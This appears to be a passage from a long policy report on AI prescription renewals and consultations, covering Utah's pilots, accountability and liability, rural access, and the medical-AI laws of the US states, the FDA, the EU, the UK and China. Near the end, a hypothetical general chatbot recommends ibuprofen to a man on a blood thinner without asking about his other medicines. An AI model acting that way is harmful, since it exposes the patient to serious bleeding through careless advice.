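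The state also set a clearer test for Nolla than it originally did for Doctronic, but whether an AI passes a 95% threshold still depends on how the company counts agreement. Doctronic's results would fail at 91% if only the first doctor's decisions counted, but pass at 97% if approval from either of two doctors were enough. Since two reviewers independently check every prescription in Nolla's pilot, Nolla could require both to agree with the AI. The state should specify this stricter test before the results come in.

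Outside evaluators have a larger role in Utah's newer pilots. The state had no plans for an independent evaluation when it launched its pilot with Doctronic, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. In October, Utah introduced pilots for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

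Under the newer rules, outside evaluators approved by the AI office will vet future proposals. For the acne and physical therapy pilots, independent technical auditors and academic health organisations will also examine anonymised records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. They can check whether a company has counted its disagreements honestly. They would also need the patient's hospital record to find a case like the man on metformin, because the AI's log would show a patient who had answered every question and had no apparent reason to see a doctor.

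## Whether a clinician is needed when the AI is as accurate

Suppose Utah's outside evaluators found that an AI renewed prescriptions as safely as doctors do. Many people would still want a doctor to approve each renewal. Some would believe that a doctor improves the advice, and others that a person must be accountable when it goes wrong. People often confuse these two claims. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, defended keeping doctors involved by asking who would want to "be treated by an LLM" for chest pain. A patient with chest pain needs an examination and an ECG, so a doctor improves the care. The example does not show that a doctor should have to approve a decision the AI makes equally well.

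Experiments can test whether a doctor improves the AI's advice, and in some of them reviewers missed most of the errors. Someone might still need to answer for the advice even if the doctor never improved it. That need might even have to justify some harm, if involving a doctor leads to worse results. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it will probably make the results worse.

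The essay relies partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). When the AI was better than people, adding a person to check it lowered performance. Most of the essay's medical evidence comes from simulations, and its co-authors Vinod and Neal Khosla have a financial interest. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal runs. But if the essay is right, a service that requires a clinician's signature only so that someone is responsible will give some patients worse advice.

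### The argument from accountability

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the case for the clinician in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. As UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) presents it, their argument has five steps:

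1. Choosing a treatment means fitting it to one patient's goals and circumstances, so there is often no single correct answer.
2. Whoever chooses also decides which risks that patient should accept, and good medicine sometimes departs from the guideline.
3. "Someone must answer for that deviation."
4. To answer for a decision, a person must have reasoned about it and have a stake in the result.
5. An AI has no stake, so a clinician must own the decision, however accurate the AI becomes.

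The first two steps are convincing for a patient like an 82-year-old woman who has an irregular heartbeat and often falls. A blood thinner would make a stroke less likely but a head injury more dangerous. Her choice depends on how she lives and which outcome she fears more. There is much less to weigh when a man asks for another month of the blood pressure tablets he has taken for five years.

In the third step, "answer for" can mean explaining a decision, correcting it, paying for the harm or facing punishment. An AI can produce an explanation, but it cannot pay or lose a licence. A company can pay and correct the software, and a hospital can explain and apologise. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results automatically, without a doctor signing each one, if the results fall within set limits. The laboratory's director answers for those limits. An AI cannot take responsibility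 for an outcome, but that does not mean the responsibility must fall to a clinician who approved the individual case.

The fourth step is partly a claim about better care. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that a clinician who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. This describes a good family doctor, but a telehealth doctor who approves drafts may never meet the patient.

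Fear of blame can also distort a doctor's judgement. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the AI could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but overriding it means extra documentation and possible liability if the AI was right. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to order a biopsy, even if the patient would be better off without one.

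### A signature that adds no care

Parsons and Rodman say a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. Many signatures would not meet that condition. In the case of the man whose hospital doctor told him to stop metformin because his kidneys were failing, suppose a telehealth doctor must sign his renewal but can see only his answers and the pharmacy record. The doctor could think about the case for ten minutes and still sign. The man would then get the same tablets as he would have without the doctor, and the signature would change only who gets the blame.

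*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* describes this role as a mere "sense check" on the AI, though the clinician is still legally accountable. The signature does give the man a named person to complain to and probably an insurer who can pay, but the company could provide both without paying a doctor to sign every renewal. To improve the man's care, the doctor would need the kidney result, or the authority to refuse the renewal until it arrived.

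A lawsuit in Alabama shows how responsibility can end up with neither the doctor nor the software company. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software used fixed protocols, not AI, to mark each one as normal or abnormal. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, which put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. The doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself. Sampson's mother said a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days after that visit from a heart condition he was born with.

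In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim by a patient's widow against HeartWise, partly because interpreting his results was not the company's job. The court revived her fraud claim over how HeartWise had described its programme. It sent her negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors back to the lower court on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the doctors were at fault.

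Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer, HeartWise, avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors. But the court also revived the fraud claim, and it noted that the widow had never alleged that HeartWise designed the program negligently. The case therefore did not settle whether the maker of a badly designed program can escape liability because a doctor reviews the output.

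The widow's own cardiology expert testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. That decision came before the report, so a doctor who reads only the finished report is too late to prevent the mistake. If a clinic uses an AI on patients it was not designed for, the clinic should be held responsible for that choice, whoever signs the advice.

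### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician with a licence, a board that can discipline the clinician, and a malpractice insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this with automated renewal in Utah, where, as Nonalgorithmic reports, responsibility is spread across five parties. The table applies their list to the man on metformin, assuming the pilot no longer requires approval of every renewal.

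| Party | Part in the renewal | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wrote rules that did not require a kidney result | The state accepted the rules, and the patient said he had had his blood tests |
| Contracted physician | Reviewed an earlier batch of requests | The physician never saw this one |
| State agency | Set aside the usual rules so that the service could run | The company, not the state, made the decision |
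| Pharmacy | Dispensed the tablets | The prescription was valid, and the pharmacist could not see the hospital's results |
| Patient | Answered the questions and accepted the terms | He had misunderstood the hospital doctor |

Each defence is at least partly reasonable, so the man might have to pursue several parties at once. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic denies in its terms of service that the service creates a physician–patient relationship, which a malpractice claim normally depends on. The terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. The state's agreement frees the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. Without that record, the man could struggle to prove what the AI asked him. However, the company carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients'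 legal remedies.

Responsibility for an ordinary renewal can also be unclear. The doctor may be covering for a colleague and may never have seen the hospital's note, and the hospital and pharmacy may share the blame. Suing a doctor is slow and expensive, but the patient can at least identify a person who owed him a duty of care. In the later phases of the Utah pilot, a patient could easily mistake the doctor's name on his renewal for a sign that a doctor had considered his case.

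### Making the company answer

A simpler arrangement would make the company that runs the AI responsible for every renewal, with enough insurance to pay for any harm. Medical Economics (2025) reports a comparison with self-driving cars, whose makers have faced claims for compensation under product liability law when their systems malfunctioned. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

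Full liability would also give the company a reason to pay for a doctor's review where it prevents enough harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious injury costs the company $500,000, a doctor's check costs $10, and the check prevents 40% of injuries. The check would then save the company money if more than 1 in 20,000 unchecked consultations led to a serious injury.

| Drug | Renewals that cause serious injury | Expected cost of injury per renewal | Saved by a $10 check | Saved by the company if damages stop at $100,000 |
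|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablet | 1 in 50,000 | $10 | $4 | $0.80 |
| Blood thinner | 1 in 10,000 | $50 | $20 | $4 |

A company that paid for all the harm would drop the check on the blood pressure tablet and keep the one on the blood thinner. If its terms capped damages at $100,000, it would have a financial reason to drop both, even though the check on the blood thinner prevents harm worth twice its cost. A cap on damages can therefore make the service less safe, as well as leaving an injured patient with less money.

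This incentive works only if patients find out that the AI harmed them and can prove it. The man on metformin might never learn that the renewal made him ill. According to Bettelheim, the difficulties include proving fault in an opaque model, dividing responsibility among several developers, and handling damage that appears only later. A small company could also go bankrupt before it paid, which is one reason the American Medical Association wants compulsory insurance for AI companies. The state should also require companies to keep full records, because otherwise patients have little evidence.

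*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) suggests another option, which is to license the AI much as a state licenses a doctor. A regulator could then withdraw the licence of a system that harmed patients. Because software has no career to lose, the threat would influence the company behind it.

Parsons and Rodman mean more by ownership than money and licences. A harmed patient may want to hear what happened from someone with the power to stop it happening again. A service could name a clinician who sets the AI's rules, can suspend it, and meets the patients it harms. This clinician would answer for the service without approving each renewal. The woman considering a blood thinner could reasonably also want a clinician who knows her and will still be available if she bleeds.

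Services may also keep the signing doctor for financial reasons. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, so a doctor's signature might be the only way for a service to get paid, even if it doesn't help the patient.

### Patients with no doctor to wait for

The case against mandatory review is strongest where there are few doctors. Alon Bergman co-wrote *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, a *JAMA* viewpoint from April 2026. He told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, about a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its physicians, where patients might wait weeks for an appointment or drive for hours. Bergman argues that AI that helps the remaining doctors work faster can add only so much care, because the number of doctors still sets the limit. He thinks capacity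 really expands only if the AI handles some care with little or no supervision.

Suppose 300 people a week want a consultation in a district whose one doctor has 30 hours for them. At 20 minutes each, the doctor can see 90. If the AI interviews everyone and the doctor spends 12 minutes approving each case, 150 people get help and the other 150 get none. If the AI instead handles the simplest 70% of cases alone, it helps 210 people, and the doctor has time to see the remaining 90 for the full 20 minutes each.

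At an error rate of 5%, the AI would give bad advice to about ten patients a week, and to more if it misjudged which cases were simple. But mandatory review would leave 150 people without a consultation. Some would get better anyway, some would wait too long, and others would ask a general chatbot, which cannot pass them to a doctor. The chatbot's maker may accept no responsibility for the advice, so mandatory review could defeat its purpose of ensuring that somebody is responsible for every consultation.

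For these patients, AI should be compared with the care they would otherwise get, which may be much worse than a careful doctor's. The quality of that care is hard to measure. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that researchers do not know exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that studies of AI need this figure for comparison.

The alternative can also change once a clinic adopts AI, because a clinic that meets demand with software has less reason to recruit a second doctor. Robert Wachter, another co-author of the April viewpoint, has predicted in a book that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, while AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors disagree in the August essay, because they expect AI alone to become the better service. If Wachter is right, poorer patients will bear more of the risk of unsupervised AI.

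Requiring a doctor's signature would not necessarily protect patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) cites a scholar's warning that rushed working conditions, which are most common in less well-funded settings, leave little room for careful oversight. The signature is therefore most likely to be a formality in clinics where doctors have the least time.

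The access argument is weaker for some services than for others. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* presents the state's pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost. But the AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, so it cannot help someone who has never managed to see one. Gerke and colleagues, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, question whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem. The pilot's stated purpose is to help people keep taking their medicines, but a faster renewal does little for a patient who forgets tablets or stops taking them because of side effects.

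Even Bergman would keep some role for clinicians. He would require the AI to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work under supervision in the clinic before receiving a time-limited licence for particular tasks. In his rural example, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician.

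### What patients want

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians surveyed by Sermo, a network for doctors, said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None said AI should manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey is evidence of what doctors want, and they have their own work and status to protect.

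There is less evidence about patients, and it is less consistent. In survey data cited by epocrates, nearly 60% of Americans worry that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. Someone could have that worry about AI in a doctor's office and still be glad to renew a prescription without an appointment. In some earlier research, people preferred a doctor even if this meant a greater risk of misdiagnosis. Yet many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms, and some in Utah have asked an AI to renew their prescriptions. They may do this more for cost and convenience than out of trust.

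Emanuel told Southwick that the public forgives a fatal error more readily when a person made it than when a machine did. A patient who feels this way is entitled to choose a doctor, even a less accurate one. This is a weaker reason to require a doctor for everyone, because patients who don't feel this way would also have to accept the delay and the extra errors.

A more useful survey would offer people a realistic choice, such as an AI renewal now for $4 or a doctor's decision tomorrow for $39, and tell them how often each goes wrong and who pays if a patient is harmed. It should also report separately the answers of people without a regular doctor, since they have the most to gain from the AI and the least chance of getting help if it is wrong.

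A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would require patients to acknowledge expressly that an autonomous AI is treating them (*AI Clinical Services Act*, 2026). This would be better than a sentence buried in the terms of service. But a patient whose only alternative is a three-week wait may click "accept" without wanting an AI to decide, so the service should show the price and waiting time for a doctor on the same screen.

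## What laws and professional bodies require

Laws on AI consultations impose four main types of requirement: a licensed person must make the decision, a clinician must be able to intervene, the service must tell the patient about the AI, and a regulator must authorise the product. All four can apply to the same service. A Californian clinic whose AI drafts prescriptions needs a licensed prescriber, may have to label AI-generated messages, and may be using software regulated as a medical device.

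These rules depend mostly on who runs the AI, what its maker says it is for, and whether a clinician checks what it produces. Few of them depend on how accurate the AI is.

### A licensed person must decide

Under US federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The states decide who gets a licence, so Utah had to set aside some of its own rules before its pilots could begin. The legal news service Mondaq lists these as rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

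Utah cannot waive the federal wording. Public Citizen, drawing on an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, notes that it is unclear whether "practitioner" can cover something that isn't human. The question hardly arises while a doctor approves each renewal, because the doctor is the practitioner, but it will matter if the AI starts sending out renewals under the name of a doctor who hasn't seen them.

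A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would count an AI as a practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, cleared or authorised the software. Doctronic would probably fail the FDA condition, since an agency spokesperson told Perrone in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Penn LDI describes a federal bill on AI prescribing as pending.

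Some state lawmakers want to license the software itself. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* names Idaho House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766, which would create licences for AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision and would require audits. According to Perrone, many such bills follow the Cicero Institute's template. Other states may reach the same result through regulatory sandboxes like Utah's. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states that have active programmes but have not settled who has authority over clinical AI.

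Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows a company to offer therapy to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make "independent therapeutic decisions" or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

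The Act therefore allows AI to produce a treatment plan if a clinician approves it before release, but does not allow AI to conduct therapy under live supervision. A service like Therabot, in which clinicians can step in within minutes, would apparently break the law if it offered therapy in Illinois, however closely the clinicians watched. The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It may not protect someone who confides in a general chatbot, because the chatbot's maker can say that it never offered therapy. In the same year, Nevada passed a law barring companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental or behavioural health care.

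In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for supervising internet diagnosis and treatment, which apply to all online care by medical institutions. The rules require doctors to verify their identity before they see patients. Article 13 bars AI software from impersonating or replacing the doctor. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and bars AI from generating prescriptions automatically.

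Renewing a prescription without a doctor's approval, as Utah plans, would plainly break these rules. Having an AI take a history before the doctor arrives seems acceptable. It is less clear whether an AI may fill in a penicillin prescription for the doctor to sign, which is the A2 arrangement on Liu and Liu's scale. A strict reading of "automatically generate" would forbid even the draft, while a looser one would forbid only a prescription that the doctor had not decided on.

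China's 2018 rules limit treatment at internet hospitals mainly to follow-up of common and chronic diseases that a doctor has already diagnosed. They exclude first visits, so the woman with the sore throat would have trouble using one of these hospitals. The government still promotes AI that assists doctors in primary care, and under a November 2025 policy it aims to make such AI available almost everywhere by 2030.

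In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner" before anyone supplies a prescription-only medicine. Appropriate practitioners include doctors, dentists, and nurses and pharmacists with prescribing qualifications, but not software. A British service could let an AI prepare a prescription for one of these people to sign, but it would need a change in the law to copy the later phases of the Utah pilot.

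### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in 2026 that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. It announced the policy after its November meeting, under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The AMA is a professional association and cannot license anyone. Its policy commits it to lobby against bills like those in Idaho and Iowa but does not bind the companies or the states.

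In March, members of the American Medical Association (AMA) submitted AMA Resolution 1, which opposed AI prescribing and independent licences for AI. In June, the AMA's House of Delegates passed a resolution calling for laws requiring AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" (quoted in Awesome Capital, *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026). It also called for a study of AI licensure. The AMA summarised its June policies as treating AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

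These words would rule out a renewal that no doctor has directed, but they do not specify the form of oversight. A doctor could direct an AI by approving each draft, or by writing the criteria for penicillin months in advance. The AMA's demand for "meaningful physician oversight" suggests something closer to approving each draft, though the June summary does not say how much time or information a reviewing doctor needs.

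The association's August framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, is broader still. As Axios describes it, doctors' tasks will change with the technology, but their responsibilities for human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of AI will stay much the same. A telehealth service could not determine from these principles whether a doctor must sign an amlodipine renewal.

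Bruce (2026) reported in *Becker's Hospital Review* that in October the AMA published another framework, on AI agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. That sounds more open to autonomy than the November policy. The two could be compatible if an AI can earn the authority to perform a task but never hold a physician's licence. A state could then permit AI renewals without licensing the AI, although the AMA would probably object if no physician was directing it.

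In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors, specialists and students, asked Utah's medical board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight of AI renewals.

### A clinician must be able to intervene

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without requiring a person to approve each decision. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

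Live supervision fits this wording well, since the clinician can stop the conversation. Approval before release also fits, provided the doctor has enough information and time to reject a draft. It is less clear that retrospective review fits. A clinician who reads a 10% sample cannot stop a particular prescription, but may be able to suspend the whole system when errors rise. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator might accept retrospective review for allergy tablets and refuse it for blood thinners.

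The Act names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Awareness may not protect patients much. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained in AI. A doctor with 18 seconds for each draft could miss the carbimazole despite knowing about automation bias and having a stop button.

The EU's AI Act treats AI used in a consultation as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Under EU medical-device law, this generally includes software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, which falls in class IIa or higher. The Act also lists AI for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. An AI that only books appointments would normally meet neither condition.

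Article 14 does not yet apply to either group. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The earlier date applies to uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage, and the later one to products that need assessment under other laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. If lawmakers accept this, how Article 14 applies to medical AI could change before 2028.

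Until then, device law requires evidence of safety and control of known risks, so a company cannot sell an untested diagnostic AI. But that law imposes no general duty of human oversight like the one in Article 14. A company could control a risk by requiring a doctor's approval or by adding a technical safeguard, if the assessing body accepted its evidence.

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene. If the decision uses health data, the service will usually need the patient's explicit consent. An automatic refusal to renew a heart drug would probably count as significant, while a suggestion to drink fluids probably would not.

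A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person nominally reviews it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue that a doctor who signs every draft relies on the AI in much the same way, though the ruling did not concern medicine. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Utah's draft bill gives far more detail about what "meaningful" requires, including five kinds of review that don't count.

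In England, the NHS also makes a clinician responsible for the system as a whole. Its clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use health software, each require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The officer oversees a record of hazards and how the organisation controls them. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England also expects users to review the output before acting on it. A hospital that installed an AI to take histories would therefore need the safety officer even if a doctor read every summary.

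The World Health Organization's guidance is advisory. Its 2021 report on the ethics of AI in health lists protecting autonomy as a principle, under which "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The Utah service in its final phase might arguably keep humans in control of the system, but keeping them in control of every decision is much harder. The organisation's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which covers chatbots that patients use by themselves, warns about automation bias and recommends independent audits of widely used models after release.

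### The service must tell the patient

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

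Any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" is also exempt. The woman with the sore throat would see a disclaimer if the clinic's AI answered her directly, but need not see one if a doctor read the same answer first. The exemption is sensible because a doctor who checks and signs a message has adopted it, and a label might make patients distrust sound advice. It also gives clinics a reason to have someone review the AI's messages.

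AB 3030 sets no minimum for the review. A doctor who opened a draft for 18 seconds might say that he had read and reviewed it, and the patient would then get neither the disclaimer nor the instructions for reaching a person. Biro and colleagues found that doctors often miss errors in AI drafts. Some patients would want to know that a machine wrote the message, since they might then check the advice against what they know about themselves. It would be better to keep the contact instructions in every message, because they are easy to include and useful however carefully the doctor read the draft.

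Live supervision would not normally qualify for the exemption. If the AI's reply reaches the patient before the doctor has read it, the reply should carry the disclaimer. In California, a clinic using an arrangement like Mo's, in which a doctor rates each reply within 15 minutes, would need to label the chat.

Texas has no comparable exemption, so a doctor in Houston who checks every draft must still tell the patient about the AI, unlike a doctor in Los Angeles. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires providers to tell patients, no later than the day the service begins, that they use AI in their care. In an emergency, they must do so as soon as reasonably possible. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they disclose it and review the records the AI creates.

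Since January 2026, a second Californian law, AB 489, has barred AI products from using terms that imply their advice comes from a licensed human professional. Unlike AB 3030, it applies to companies that don't run a clinic. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Lee" would violate the law, but it might not if it gave the same advice under a plainly artificial name.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026 and covers general chatbots as well as clinical ones. It does not cover telling patients whether a doctor will read the conversation, which is often more useful for them to know.

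### A regulator must authorise the product

In the United States, medical software is generally a device that the FDA may regulate, but Congress excluded some tools that support clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the exclusion. The software must meet all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
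- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

An AI that interviews the woman with the sore throat and gives her doctor a ranked list of likely causes, with reasons, could fall outside device regulation. But under the law Congress wrote, the AI is a device if it also analyses a photograph of her tonsils, even if she took the picture for some other purpose.

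Until this year, the FDA was stricter with software that gave a clinician only one recommendation. Under its new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is software that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider.

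The FDA's leniency doesn't extend to urgent decisions, because the agency thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can benefit from the leniency, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. Similarly, the FDA would be lenient towards a tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury. An AI that assessed the woman with the sore calf for a clot would probably still be regulated.

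By the same reasoning, a doctor who signs 200 drafts an hour has no time for independent review. But the FDA's test depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a clinic's workload does not obviously turn an excluded tool into a device. The guidance does recommend showing the clinician any missing or unexpected data, which would include a line such as "regular medicines: not asked". The guidance is advice to developers, who may meet the law in other ways.

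The exclusion does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, which the FDA says does "meet the definition of a device". In Google's g-AMIE study, only the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis, so a commercial version might qualify for the exclusion. In Google's Boston experiment, AMIE offered possible diagnoses to the patients, which would probably make a commercial version a device even with a doctor watching.

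Under an older policy that the guidance leaves in place, the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for simple tools such as symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. A second guidance covers wellness products such as activity trackers. According to Mondaq, a wellness product's notifications may not name a disease, call a result abnormal or recommend treatment. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that makers must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The wellness guidance would therefore cover a watch that suggests more sleep, but not an AI that diagnoses a sore throat.

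On this reading, Utah's prescribing AI looks like a device, and Penn LDI argues that it is one under the FDA's guidance. But the agency has not intervened in the pilots, and Deseret News (2026) reports that the FDA has indicated that autonomous prescribing is outside its scope. According to Penn LDI, Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing falls under state laws on the practice of medicine. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told the columnist Leana Wen that the FDA's silence on such a novel use was "quite stunning".

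The state is right that states control who may prescribe. But a state licence or waiver doesn't change what the software does, as the critics point out. It still analyses a patient's answers and decides on treatment. A doctor's licence, similarly, does not exempt the doctor's X-ray machine from device law. If the FDA keeps its present position, a company could avoid federal review by giving its AI more authority, because a tool that advises patients is a device while one that prescribes for them would fall outside the agency's scope. Patients would be safer if both the state and the FDA had to approve an AI before it could prescribe, as the Healthy Technology Act proposes.

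The FDA may be reconsidering its approach. On 18 August it published a discussion paper on generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper places functions on a scale from giving information to acting autonomously, for example by prescribing. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a second scale, for the harm a wrong output could do, and adds that tools for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards.

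This scheme resembles Liu and Liu's gradient but adds a measure of harm. It would distinguish an acne cream from a blood thinner, which the present rules do badly. The AMA has also called for oversight based on risk. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a policy change.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Under current rules, many symptom checkers have been in class I, the lowest class, which lets makers declare that their products comply without an outside assessment. Patients therefore cannot assume that an outside body has examined a registered symptom checker. The EU would usually require such an assessment for the same software. The MHRA has planned to move more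 software into higher classes, and it runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock to study products that fit the rules poorly. In September 2025, it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### A chatbot that recommends a painkiller

Suppose a 67-year-old man hurts his back in the garden and asks a general chatbot which painkiller to buy. A pharmacist would probably ask what else he is taking, but the chatbot recommends ibuprofen at the dose on the packet without asking. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and the combination makes serious bleeding more likely.

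| Rule | Does it reach this advice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK prescribing laws | No | He can buy ibuprofen without a prescription |
| Illinois therapy law | No | The advice is not therapy |
| China's rules for internet care | Probably not | They apply to medical institutions |
| California's AB 3030 | No | No clinic or doctor's office sent the message |
| California's AB 489 | Only if the chatbot implies that a licensed human is advising him | It bars impersonation, not bad advice |
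| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Yes | He must know that he is talking to an AI |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Probably not | It applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027 |
| FDA device rules | Arguably | The software recommends a treatment to a patient |

Device law is the only rule in the table that could have required evidence about the advice itself, but whether it applies depends on what the maker intends. A company can say that it built a general assistant, that the man chose to ask about his back, and that its terms tell users to consult a doctor. The same defence is available under EU and British device law, where the test is also mainly the purpose the maker gives in its labels, instructions and advertising.

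The defence is fairly strong for a chatbot sold for writing letters and code. It weakens once the company invites users to connect their medical records and promotes the product for health questions, as OpenAI does. The man's request was also specific. Under its older policy, the FDA tolerates some software that helps patients manage their conditions, provided it doesn't suggest specific treatments. Advice to take ibuprofen doesn't meet that condition.

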